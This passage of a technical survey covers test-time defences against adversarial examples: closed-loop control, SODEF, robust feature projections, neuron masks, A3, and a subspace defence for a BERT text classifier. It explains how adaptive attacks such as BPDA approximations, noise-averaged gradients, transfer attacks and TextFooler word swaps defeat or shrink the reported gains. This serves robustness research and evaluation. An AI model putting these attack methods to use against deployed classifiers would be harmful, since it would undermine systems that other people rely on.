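Let x₀ be the image and xₜ the activation that enters layer t. The controller adds a correction uₜ before the layer acts:

xₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(xₜ + uₜ).

If every uₜ is zero, this is the static model. An aircraft's controller can compare the plane's position with a planned route, but at inference nobody knows what the clean activations would have been. Chen and colleagues use the distance to each layer's learned manifold instead. They choose the corrections that minimise

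the sum over all layers of ½‖Eₜ(xₜ + uₜ) − (xₜ + uₜ)‖² + (c/2)‖uₜ‖²,

where Eₜ is the projection onto the manifold of layer t. The constant c puts a price on large corrections. The correct label is unknown too, so the sum has no term for the final answer, and nothing in it directly rewards a correct classification.

The defender learns each Eₜ in advance from clean data. In their 2021 experiments, Chen and colleagues ran 5,000 clean training images through a network and recorded the activations at five points: the image itself and the outputs of the first layer and three later blocks of layers. The linear version applies PCA at each point and keeps the leading directions. The paper's main text gives the truncation error as 1%, while the appendix describes a setting that discards up to 10% of the variance.

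The nonlinear version uses convolutional autoencoders at the first four points and PCA at the fifth. Each autoencoder has only two encoder layers and two decoder layers, to keep inference fast. The linear version often performed better. In 2021 the autoencoders learned only to reproduce clean activations. In 2022 Chen and colleagues added the classifier's cross-entropy loss, computed with the corrections switched on. They say they now look for a low-dimensional surface that roughly contains the true data manifold and on which the classifier still works, rather than trying to recover the manifold itself.

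### One layer at a time

A correction at an early layer changes every later activation, so the best corrections depend on one another. A greedy controller ignores this and minimises each layer's term separately. For a linear manifold through the origin, let Q = I − VVᵀ be the matrix that extracts the off-manifold component. Setting the derivative of the layer's term to zero gives

Q(xₜ + uₜ) + c·uₜ = 0, so uₜ = −Qxₜ/(1 + c).

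The corrected activation keeps the whole on-manifold component of xₜ and a fraction a = c/(1 + c) of the off-manifold component. The greedy solution is therefore a partial projection with λ = 1/(1 + c). At c = 0 it is a full projection, and at c = 1 it removes half of the off-manifold component.

Chen and colleagues used this solution to calculate how much of an attack survives. In the simplest case, each layer is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Such a layer carries the clean subspace at its input onto the clean subspace at its output, so whatever was off the manifold stays off it. Each correction then multiplies the off-manifold component by a. If z is the attacker's change to the image, the activation after t layers differs from the clean one by

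remaining squared error = a²ᵗ·‖off-manifold part of z‖² + ‖on-manifold part of z‖².

If c = 1, then a = ½. An attack of squared length 1, with 0.9 off the manifold and 0.1 along it, leaves a squared error of 0.9/4 + 0.1 = 0.325 after one layer and 0.9/64 + 0.1, or about 0.114, after three. Further layers bring the error closer to 0.1 but never below it. If the attacker instead puts 0.9 along the manifold and 0.1 off it, about 0.902 remains after three layers.

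Choosing the three corrections jointly changes little in this example. The first correction becomes larger, because removing an error early also reduces the penalties at later layers. The three factors are 5/13, 2/5 and 1/2 instead of 1/2 each, so 1/13 of the off-manifold length remains and the total squared error is about 0.105.

When the layers are not orthogonal, the theorem gives an upper bound instead of an equality. The bound adds terms that grow as the layers depart from orthogonality, and it multiplies the whole sum by the squared norm of the product of the layers. If three layers each double the length of every vector, this factor is 64, and the on-manifold part of 0.1 becomes 6.4.

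The theorem also assumes that clean activations lie exactly on each subspace, so its formula has no term for the clean information that a smaller subspace discards. A subspace with fewer dimensions therefore always looks better, because less of the attack can fit inside it.

At c = 0, the first correction removes the entire off-manifold part, so the later ones change nothing. Correcting the image alone would work just as well in this idealised orthogonal case, so any advantage from correcting every layer must come from something the case leaves out, such as nonlinear layers or badly fitted manifolds.

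### Solving for all the corrections together

Dynamic programming chooses the corrections jointly and exactly by computing the lowest possible future loss for every activation the network could have. This is impossible when each layer has thousands of dimensions. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical result in control theory, avoids the problem by giving conditions that the best corrections for a single input must satisfy.

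The principle uses a second vector at each layer, the co-state pₜ, which records how a small change in xₜ would affect the cost from that layer onward, with the sign reversed. The activations, co-states and corrections enter one function per layer, the Hamiltonian:

Hₜ = pₜ₊₁ᵀ Fₜ(xₜ + uₜ) − (the cost at layer t).

The best uₜ maximises Hₜ at every layer. This balances the cost of the correction now against its benefit later. The solver works as follows:

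1. Set every correction to zero. Chen and colleagues found that random starting values generally weakened the defence.
2. Run the network forward with the current corrections and store all the activations.
3. Set the last co-state to zero, because the final output has no cost, and work backward through the layers, computing each pₜ as the derivative of Hₜ with respect to xₜ. This is almost the same calculation as backpropagation.
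4. Move each uₜ a small step in the direction that increases Hₜ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then classify the input with the final corrections in place.

Each repetition takes about as much computation as one training step, but the weights stay fixed and the resulting corrections apply to only one input. Chen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 repetitions and kept whichever number performed best. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, so the solver may stop at corrections that are not the best overall.

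The 2022 extension uses the method of successive approximations, which is faster because several updates can share one forward and backward pass through the network. The method holds the activations and co-states from that pass fixed while it maximises each layer's Hamiltonian, then recomputes them.

### Why projection widens the margin, and its limit

A classifier's margin at an input is the length of the shortest change to that input that alters the predicted class. Chen and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that projection enlarges this margin. They consider the case where the controller corrects only the image and c is zero, so the defended system classifies P(x + δ) instead of x + δ.

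Suppose x is a clean image on the manifold M, and m is the distance from x to the nearest point of M that the classifier assigns to another class. If M is flat, projection never moves two points further apart, so P(x + δ) lies within ‖δ‖ of x, and any δ shorter than m does not change the classifier's answer. If M is curved, P(x + δ) can be as far as 2‖δ‖ from x, so the guarantee covers only δ shorter than m/2. Without projection, the margin may be far smaller than m, as in the two-dimensional example with the tilted boundary.

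Chen and colleagues give a similar example in the plane. Their classifier classifies every clean point correctly and every attacked point incorrectly. After the points are projected onto a line, it classifies them all correctly.

The margin after projection cannot exceed m, because an attacker who moves that far along M reaches the other class and leaves the controller nothing to correct. The same attack works against a controller at every layer if the activations also stay on the hidden manifolds.

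Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their seemingly adaptive process forms deterministic decision boundaries. The controller computes new corrections for each input, but the defended network as a whole is still a fixed function from images to labels, so an attacker can search for adversarial examples as they would against any other network.

The 2022 paper also extends the error bound to nonlinear layers and curved manifolds. It assumes that each manifold is the set of points where a smooth function f equals zero, and that the derivative of f has full rank everywhere. Such a manifold has no corners or crossings and has the same dimension throughout. Within a small enough region, the manifold is nearly flat and a smooth layer is nearly linear, so the linear calculation holds approximately for small attacks. The approximation gets worse as the attack grows or as the manifold and the layers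 bend more sharply.

Real networks and data fit these assumptions only loosely. ReLU, the usual activation function, is not differentiable at zero. Different classes may also lie on manifolds of different dimensions, in which case no single dimension suits them all.

### The published results

The 2021 experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly with ResNet-20, a small residual network. Residual networks add each layer's output to its input, so the activations change gradually and an error at one layer tends to show up at the next. Chen and colleagues reported the following accuracies for the linear version on CIFAR-10, static network first, corrected network second. All attacks are 20-step PGD.

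| Network and training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ordinary training | 92% → 88% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 31% | 0% → 11% |
| DenseNet-40, ordinary training | 92% → 89% | 0% → 52% | 0% → 37% | 0% → 17% |
| ResNet-20, softened labels | 93% → 89% | 10% → 60% | 1% → 49% | 0% → 26% |
| ResNet-20, trained on FGSM attacks | 92% → 90% | 1% → 60% | 0% → 36% | 0% → 10% |
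| ResNet-20, trained on PGD attacks | 83% → 80% | 74% → 73% | 63% → 65% | 40% → 46% |

The gains were large for networks with little robustness and small for the network trained on PGD attacks. Chen and colleagues expected this because they think adversarial training already brings attacked activations onto the learned subspace. The autoencoder version matched PCA at ε = 2/255, but its accuracy fell to 2% at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the correction reduced clean accuracy more, from 69% to 60% for the ordinary ResNet-20. That network's accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 17% at ε = 2/255 but only to 1% at 8/255.

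Under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, the ordinary ResNet-20 with PCA corrections scored 75%, 75% and 76% as ε rose from 2/255 to 8/255, although an attacker with four times the budget should do more damage. CW searches for a small change that only just produces a wrong answer, so it probably didn't use the extra budget once it had fooled the static network. The correction would then have had to undo only a change barely large enough to fool that network.

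Chen and colleagues also compared their solver with simpler forms of projection. Under PGD at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, correcting all the layers gave accuracy 43 points higher than correcting the image alone. Under the same attack, the joint solver scored 50% and the greedy solution scored 4%. At ε = 4/255, they scored 31% and 0%, respectively.

This comparison fits the theory poorly, because the error theorem describes the greedy solution. In the theorem's idealised setting, joint corrections improve on greedy ones only slightly. In the experiment, greedy projection left clean accuracy at 92% and gave almost no protection, so removing off-manifold components layer by layer cannot explain most of the reported gain. The solver's repeated steps may shift the activations enough to spoil an attack tuned to the static network. If so, the gain would shrink against an attacker who accounted for the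 solver.

Another experiment seems to contradict the claim that the method does not correct attacks along the manifold. Jalal and colleagues designed an attack that defeats Defense-GAN by searching among the images its generator can produce. At ε = 8/255, this attack reduced the ordinary ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%, and the linear correction raised it to 78%.

Chen and colleagues explain that the attack produced no off-manifold difference between attacked and clean activations at the image, but did produce one at the four later points, where it measured 0.016, 0.0438, 0.0107 and 0.0552. The attack kept the image on its manifold but was not designed to keep the hidden activations on theirs. The experiment therefore supports correcting several layers against this attack, but an attacker who knows about the hidden manifolds could try to follow them too.

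The 2022 paper repeats the tests on two standard datasets and a harder one, and again finds consistent gains against various kinds of perturbation.

### The adaptive attack

The 2021 paper discusses an attacker who knows the network and every embedding function, but Chen and colleagues considered it impractical for such an attacker to succeed. They reasoned that the attack would have to leave zero reconstruction error at every layer, so that the controller had nothing to correct. Gradient methods could not guarantee finding such an input, and a grid search backward through the layers would take an enormous amount of computation.

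Croce and colleagues rejected both parts of this argument. The attacker only needs the final answer to be wrong, even if the corrections aren't zero, and a large correction can still fail. The attacker also doesn't need the solver's exact gradient, because an approximation may be good enough.

In their approximation, the attacker runs the defence as usual to obtain the corrections uₜ, treats them as constants, and computes the gradient of the final forward pass alone. This is a form of BPDA, and it ignores how changing the image would alter the corrections.

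No trained models were available, so Croce and colleagues trained their own ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the published code and fitted the PCA subspaces to 5,000 images. Some settings were undocumented, so they searched for values that came close to the published results. They chose ε = 2/255, where Chen and colleagues had reported 50% robust accuracy, because the reported 11% at 8/255 was already uncompetitive. The reproduction had 89.1% clean accuracy.

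| Attack at ε = 2/255 | Robust accuracy with the correction |
|---|---|
| 20-step PGD, transferred from the static network | 34.5% |
| 20-step PGD with the approximate gradient | 9.5% |
| 100-step APGD with the approximate gradient | 5.6% |

The static network scored 0%, so the correction still had some effect. But an attack that used a crude gradient and no restarts removed roughly five sixths of the apparent gain. The true robust accuracy may be even lower.

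The reproduction has two limitations, but neither does much to support the original claim. The transfer test gave 34.5% instead of the reported 50%, so Croce and colleagues may have tested a somewhat weaker version of the defence, but the fall from 34.5% to 5.6% happened within that same system. They also left out the adversarially trained networks, which would have taken substantial resources to recreate, but the reported gains on the PGD-trained network were small to begin with.

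A prediction took 59 times as long as with the static network, although the solver needed only five forward and four backward passes. Part of the slowdown probably comes from the implementation, so better code could reduce it. But the controller will still need the passes as long as it solves a new problem for each input.

In the journal version of the 2022 extension, published that October, Chen and colleagues argue that the method can handle many unforeseen perturbations because it needs no advance information about the attack. This argument concerns the defender's knowledge and does not address the attacker's, which is what the re-evaluation changed.

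### A layer that settles at stable points

Kang (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, took the idea of a network as a dynamical system further. The defence, SODEF, puts a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) near the end of a classifier. The classifier's features become the starting point z(0) of a path that follows

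dz/dt = g(z),

where g is a learned function, and the final layers receive the endpoint z(T).

An equilibrium is a point where g(z) = 0, so a path that starts there stays there. It is Lyapunov-stable if every path that starts close enough also remains close. Kang adds regularisers to the training loss that force the features into the neighbourhood of such points. Clean and slightly disturbed features should then end up in the same place. Strictly, this requires more than Lyapunov stability, because nearby paths must also move toward the equilibrium.

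In one dimension, the equation dz/dt = −(z − z*) moves z towards the equilibrium z*. After time T, the distance to z* is multiplied by e⁻ᵀ, so at T = 5, the value Kang used, only 0.7% of a disturbance remains. The equilibria take the place of the learned manifold, and the flow performs the projection.

A classifier must still keep its classes apart, so the features of different classes cannot all flow to the same point. The equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, with a dividing line at 0. A path that starts at 0.1 is almost at 1 by time 5, while one that starts at −0.1 is almost at −1. The flow erases small disturbances near either equilibrium, but it enlarges any disturbance that crosses the line, so the defence helps an attacker who can push the features across.

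Kang added SODEF to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Reported accuracy rose from 53.69% to 57.76% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% under ℓ2 attacks.

The evaluation included AutoAttack images transferred from the TRADES classifier, but most of these were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on the TRADES classifier for 100 steps with three losses, kept the images with the highest loss, and tested SODEF on them. For 1,000 test images, accuracy with SODEF was 60.9% on the transferred AutoAttack versions but 52.2% on the APGD versions. The TRADES classifier without SODEF scored 53.9%. For ℓ2 attacks, the corresponding figures were 66.8%, 58.2% and 59.1%.

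A larger network gave the same result. Kang had reported robust accuracy of 71.28% with SODEF and 66.56% without it, but the transferred APGD images reduced the defended network's accuracy to 65.02%. Counting an image as robust only if the network also classified it correctly under AutoAttack lowered this to 64.20%. Croce and colleagues did not need to compute a gradient through the differential equation. SODEF increased inference time the least of the nine defences, taking twice as long as the static model.

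### The other seven defences

The remaining defences in the study correct the image rather than the activations, though two of them use activations to decide how to change it. Hwang and colleagues trained a network to recognise attacked images from the classifier's intermediate activations, then changed each image until that network classified it as clean. Mao and colleagues used the intermediate activations to change the image so that altered copies of it had similar representations. Shi and colleagues changed the image until the classifier gave consistent answers for altered copies of it.

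Wu and colleagues raised the classifier's loss for all classes at once, expecting wrong predictions to be less stable than right ones. Alfarra and colleagues pushed each image toward the class the classifier had predicted. Qian and colleagues took one step toward images that a second network classified as clean, and Yoon and colleagues added noise and then took ten score-based denoising steps.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and inference time as a multiple of the static model's.

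| Defence by | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
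| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The defence by Alfarra and colleagues could not have worked as intended, because making a classifier more confident in its own answer does not change the answer, so the decision boundary stays where it was. The higher confidence only flattens the loss, which disrupts attacks that rely on scores or gradients. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, and measured identical accuracy with and without the defence.

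To attack Shi and colleagues' defence, Croce and colleagues had to average the gradients over all the intermediate images, which steers the whole sequence toward a wrong answer. A standard BPDA attack would use only the gradient at the final corrected image. Yoon and colleagues' defence didn't require BPDA, because every step had an exact gradient. The attack did need to average over 200 draws of the noise, which was enough to halve the reported accuracy.

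Hwang and colleagues' defence did better on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, against attacks with ε = 12/255. The static network scored 10.5%. With the defence, accuracy was 62.0% under transferred attacks and 29.1% under direct ones, and a longer direct attack reduced it to 25.0%. This is still an improvement, but Croce and colleagues could reach more than 40% with standard adversarial training, which adds no computation at inference.

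### What the study found and recommended

Five of the nine defences were applied to a network that was already adversarially robust. None of them improved it, and four scored below the static model. Some of these deficits, such as SODEF's 1.7 points, are small for tests on 1,000 images, so the evidence that the defences didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

The other four defences all added some robustness to static networks that had little or none. Yoon and colleagues' defence added the most, at 33.7 points, but still left its network far less robust than adversarially trained classifiers. Closed-loop control added 5.6 points, under an attack only a quarter as large.

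Croce and colleagues do not conclude that test-time defences are hopeless. They make several recommendations for testing new ones:

1. Transfer strong attacks from the static model, and from other public models as well.
2. Use attacks that need only scores or labels, such as Square Attack and RayS, to check that the defended system really is more robust than the static one.
3. Attack the complete system with APGD, using several losses and restarts, and compute exact gradients wherever possible.
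4. If those gradients fail, try more than one approximation, including gradients taken from the defence's intermediate steps.
5. If the defence is random, average over its randomness or fix the random seed at each step of the attack.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and make sure that it is stronger than the generic ones.

The sixth recommendation is meant to prevent a mistake in two of the original papers, by Mao and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues, where the adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one. An attacker who knows more can always fall back on the simpler method, so both groups could have taken this result as a sign that their adaptive attacks were poor.

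Croce and colleagues also ask researchers to weigh any gain in robustness against the computation it requires. They suggest that slow inference could become an advantage if each extra calculation by the defender forced the attacker to do many more. Closed-loop control did not force this extra work, because the attacker could treat the finished corrections as constants and skip the backward pass through the solver.

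## Fixed linear projections: robust features, clean subspaces and neuron masks

Closed-loop control is slow because it solves a new optimisation problem for every input. A defender can avoid this by choosing one correction matrix before deployment and applying it to every activation. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) places this matrix just before the last layer, where it adds no inference time.

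### Which directions to keep

Let φ(x) be the feature vector that enters the last layer and β_c the weights for class c, so that the class's score is β_cᵀφ(x). Singh and colleagues define the robustness of a feature map f for class c as

s_c(f) = E[min over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ Δ of y_c·β_cᵀf(x̃)],

where y_c is the target value for the class and Δ is the attacker's Euclidean limit. The value is high if the score still agrees with the target after the worst permitted change. They consider only linear maps f(x) = Mφ(x).

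Their theorem holds in a regression model, not for a real classifier. It assumes that the targets are the trained network's own scores plus independent noise with mean zero and variance at most σ². It also assumes that moving the image by a distance r moves the features by at most L·r. Then

s_c(f) ≥ β_cᵀΣMβ_c − L·Δ·‖M‖·‖β_c‖·√(σ² + β_cᵀΣβ_c).

Here Σ = E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] is the feature covariance (strictly, only if the features have mean zero), and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. Every orthogonal projection has ‖M‖ = 1, so only the first term depends on which directions M keeps. If these are eigenvectors uᵢ of Σ with eigenvalues λᵢ, the first term is the sum of the scores

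s_c(uᵢ) = λᵢ(β_cᵀuᵢ)².

PCA ranks directions by λᵢ alone. With this score, a direction ranks high only if the features vary along it and the class's weights make use of it. The method then has four steps:

1. Compute Σ and its eigenvectors from the clean training images.
2. For each class, select the K eigenvectors with the highest scores.
3. Collect the selected eigenvectors of all classes as the columns of a matrix U.
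4. Replace the last layer's weights β by UUᵀβ.

The fourth step works because βᵀ(UUᵀφ(x)) = (UUᵀβ)ᵀφ(x), so projecting the features gives the same scores as projecting the weights once in advance. The defended network has the same size and speed as the static one. On a ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues measured 0.370 milliseconds per image with the projection and 0.369 without it.

The theorem does not explain why discarding directions should help. No direction has a negative score, so the bound is highest when the defender keeps them all. The ranking would also be the same at Δ = 0, with no attacker, and Singh and colleagues prove that the score equally measures how informative a direction is on clean data. Projection shortens the weights, so the same change in the features moves the class score less. The proof loses this benefit when it replaces the length of the projected weights, ‖Mβ_c‖,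 with the larger quantity ‖M‖·‖β_c‖.

### The choice of subspace dimension

This effect appears in a small example. Suppose the features are three uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variances 9, 1 and 0.04, so Σ is diagonal. The classifier outputs the sign of z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃. As in the theorem, we take the full classifier's answers on clean inputs as correct. The scores λβ² of the three directions are 9, 1 and 0.16.

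The third direction supplies only 1.6% of the variance of the classifier's output. But an attacker who can move the features by a distance r can change the output by r times the length of the weight vector, and the third direction supplies 4 of the 6 units of that vector's squared length. Dropping it shortens the vector from 2.45 to 1.41, and dropping the second direction as well shortens it to 1. If the attacker knows the projection, the accuracies are:

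| Directions kept | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, r = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 70.1% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 81.2% | 71.5% |

Dropping the third direction lowers clean accuracy by four points but raises accuracy under either attack by much more. Dropping the second lowers clean accuracy by another seven points and helps only against the stronger attack, so the best number of directions depends on which attack the defender expects.

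For real networks, Singh and colleagues set K to the number of classes, because the eigenvalues fall sharply after that many. They link this drop to neural collapse, the tendency of a fully trained network to map all images of a class to nearly the same feature vector. Tuning K by grid search instead gave values between 15 and 35 on four CIFAR-10 networks, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 to 0.3 points over K = 10.

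### Gains over adversarially trained networks

The folded network is an ordinary differentiable classifier, so a standard attack on it is already adaptive. Singh and colleagues tested both networks they trained themselves and published ones, mostly from RobustBench, by Carmon, Engstrom, Rice, Pang, Wang, Salman and their colleagues. The table gives a selection. Where the projection is fixed, K equals the number of classes. Attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use ε = 8/255, and those on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, use 4/255.

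| Dataset | Static network | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, trained on PGD | PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, TRADES | PGD | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, Engstrom | AutoAttack | 87.03% → 87.01% | 49.25% → 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, Wang | AutoAttack | 92.44% → 92.33% | 67.31% → 67.29% |
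| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, trained on PGD | PGD | 55.30% → 55.27% | 20.08% → 20.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, Pang | AutoAttack | 63.66% → 63.01% | 31.08% → 31.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, Wang | AutoAttack | 72.58% → 72.55% | 38.83% → 39.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on PGD | PGD | 62.42% → 62.39% | 33.38% → 33.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, Salman | APGD with DLR | 64.02% → 63.91% | 34.02% → 34.68% |

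The ImageNet row comes from a variant that computes the eigenvectors from test features, so it does not directly measure the fixed projection. On CIFAR-10, the strongest static network gained nothing at K = 10 and 0.19 points with a tuned K.

Some of the other published gains are too high. For Carmon's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack reportedly rose from 59.53% to 60.72%. But FAB alone, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, reduced accuracy to 60.21%, so the gain is at most 0.7 points, not 1.2. For Rice's CIFAR-100 network, replacing the AutoAttack figure with the lowest single-attack result turns the reported gain of 0.3 points into a loss of 0.8.

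The largest reported gains, 4 to 9 points on CIFAR-10, are for networks with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Like the defence by Alfarra and colleagues, temperature scaling changes the network's confidence but not its answers, so it cannot make the network more robust. On the PGD-trained ResNet-18 with temperature scaling, accuracy under direct attack was 42.96% without the projection and 50.08% with it. Attacks transferred from the static network cut the projected network's accuracy to 41.38%, so the direct attack had missed many adversarial examples and the projection had not helped. The same happened with all four training methods that Singh and colleagues tested this way.

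Applying the projection one layer earlier, on the PGD-trained network without temperature scaling, reduced 512 channels to 10 and lowered robust accuracy from 42.20% to 36.06%. The hidden layers evidently need more than ten directions, and a defender who corrects several layers, as in closed-loop control, has to choose the dimension separately for each.

### A clean subspace for text classifiers

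Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Subspace Defense*, looked for a similar structure in BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to classify text. BERT summarises a text in one activation vector, which a linear layer classifies. Text attacks replace or misspell words, because an attacker cannot add a faint pattern to a sentence. One such attack, TextFooler, finds the words that matter most to the prediction and swaps them for synonyms until the prediction changes.

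The evidence for a clean subspace comes from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Zheng and colleagues stacked the feature vectors of clean sentences into a matrix H and those of attacked sentences into H′, then computed the singular values of H, H′ and H − H′. The squared singular values of centred features are proportional to the variances along their principal directions. The values of H and H − H′ fell off faster than those of H′. Clean features and perturbations therefore each occupy few dimensions, while attacked features, which combine the two, occupy more. This suggests that the clean and perturbation subspaces barely overlap, but the evidence is indirect, since the angles between the subspaces would have measured the overlap directly. Projecting the attacked features onto the first few clean directions made the classifier more robust, but projecting them onto their own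 main directions did not.

The defence they built on this finding needs training. A linear autoencoder with two layers replaces the fixed PCA matrix and passes its output ĥ to the classifier in place of the feature vector h. The loss is

L = L_adv + ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·HSIC(ĥ, h − ĥ).

L_adv is the classification loss on adversarial examples, which Zheng and colleagues make by perturbing the word embeddings. The second term keeps ĥ close to h. The third, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how much inputs with similar kept parts also tend to have similar discarded parts. It is zero only if the two parts are statistically independent, a stronger condition than the zero correlation that PCA guarantees. Gradient descent trains BERT and the two layers together, so the method resembles a fortified layer more than a correction to an already trained network.

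The tests covered film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), news topics (AG News), questions paired with possible answers (QNLI), logical inference (MNLI) and duplicate questions (QQP). The last three columns give accuracy under TextFooler.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary → subspace | Ordinary training | Best other defence | Subspace Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.1% → 92.3% | 5.3% | 71.0% | 78.6% |
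| AG News | 94.7% → 93.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 49.3% |
| SST-2 | 92.1% → 91.3% | 6.1% | 29.4% | 46.3% |
| QNLI | 91.6% → 91.4% | 4.7% | 17.0% | 33.5% |
| MNLI | 84.4% → 84.2% | 7.7% | 18.4% | 21.6% |
| QQP | 91.3% → 91.6% | 24.8% | 47.2% | 34.1% |

The SST-2 result is uncertain by a few points, because another table in the same paper gives 43.6% for the full method. TextFooler queries the defended model, so the projection affects which words it substitutes. But the proper adaptive test would be an attack that searches for substitutions whose effect stays inside the clean subspace, and none of the three attacks that Zheng and colleagues used, including TextFooler, does this.

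Accuracy and robustness both peaked at 5 to 10 dimensions. Above that range, clean accuracy stopped improving and robustness fell, because the subspace had room for more of the perturbation. Adding a nonlinear step between the two layers also reduced robustness. In this comparison on SST-2, it lowered accuracy under attack from 31.1% to 27.7% with five dimensions and from 28.8% to 18.4% with ten. Chen and colleagues had likewise found that linear manifolds often worked better than autoencoders in closed-loop control.

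### Masking neurons by class

A defender can also pick individual neurons instead of combinations of them. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, measured what attacks do to single neurons in five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Successful PGD attacks lowered the activations of the neurons most important to the correct class by 33% on average, raised those of the neurons most important to the wrongly predicted class by about the same amount, and hardly changed the rest. This suggested switching off the neurons important to the other classes.

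They rank the neurons in two ways. Leave-one-out ranking switches off one neuron at a time and measures the average drop in class c's score over images of that class. The other ranking uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, to compare each neuron's activations with how well the images match the class name. For 512 neurons, the first ranking takes 28 minutes and the second takes two, and either is computed only once per network.

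To classify an image, the defended network first runs on a copy with a little random noise added and turns the scores into nearly all-or-nothing class weights. It then runs on the original image, with a mask at the penultimate layer that keeps the top k neurons for the class that won the first pass. On CIFAR-10, the mask keeps 50 of the 512 or 640 neurons. The two passes double the inference time, but the method needs no training or other inputs.

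Keeping 50 neurons and setting the rest to zero is a linear projection onto the subspace spanned by those neurons' coordinate axes. But the mask does not estimate where clean activations lie or map activations to the nearest clean point. Each class has its own subspace, and the classifier's initial prediction determines which one is used. If that prediction is wrong, the mask removes the evidence for the correct class.

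Kulkarni and Weng therefore included attacks on the guess. They counted an image as robust only if it survived nine attacks, three on the defended network and six transferred from the static one. One of the direct attacks averaged gradients over 20 draws of the noise. The transferred APGD attacks kept the failed attempts with the highest loss, as Croce and colleagues recommend. With leave-one-out ranking, the results on three adversarially trained networks were:

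| Dataset and static network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% → 85.17% | 56.17% → 59.61% | 56.12% → 57.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 62.02% → 62.04% | 27.15% → 32.06% | 27.12% → 30.12% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.10% → 64.10% | 34.62% → 37.36% | 34.62% → 35.48% |

Across six CIFAR-10 networks, the average gain under all nine attacks was about 1.5 points. AutoAttack alone would have roughly doubled the apparent benefit.

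Without noise in the first pass, the WideResNet's accuracy under all nine attacks was 56.12%, the same as the static network's. A transferred attack fooled the first pass, and the mask then preserved the wrong answer. Noise without a mask gave 56.14%, and noise with randomly chosen neurons gave 56.15%, so the gain needs both the ranking and the noise. The defence draws noise only once per submission, so some of the gain may disappear if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and get a new draw each time.

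### Rescaling channels and averaging shifted copies

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, weaken activations instead of removing them. Their module, A3, sits after the last block of a convolutional network. A small learned layer assigns each channel a mask value m, close to 0 or 1. If s₁ is the total magnitude of all channels and s₂ that of the channels with m = 1, the module computes

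f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies each activation by 1 − f where m = 1 and by f where m = 0. For example, with s₁ = 999 and s₂ = 99, f is 2/3, so the channels with m = 1 keep a third of their value and the others keep two thirds.

During adversarial training, A3 also produces an amplified version of the activations by reversing the sign of the scaling. One loss term penalises the network when an attacked image with weakened activations has a higher classification loss than the clean image with amplified ones. Another pulls the scores of clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from those of the amplified version. A3 processes each input independently and adds about 0.4% to a ResNet-18's computation.

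On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 85.04% on clean images and 44.28% under AutoAttack. With A3, it scored 84.37% and 47.28%. When Gonçalves and colleagues switched A3 off at inference in the network trained with it, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 46.72%. So about 2.4 points of the 3-point gain came from the changed training and only 0.6 from the rescaling. Under 100-step PGD, the rescaling appeared to add 8 points (48.87% to 57.01%). Most of that increase is probably due to PGD missing adversarial examples, since the stronger attacks in AutoAttack found them for many of the same images.

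Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, need no training at all. They shift the image by up to d pixels horizontally and vertically, compute the features of every shifted copy, move each feature map back into place, and average:

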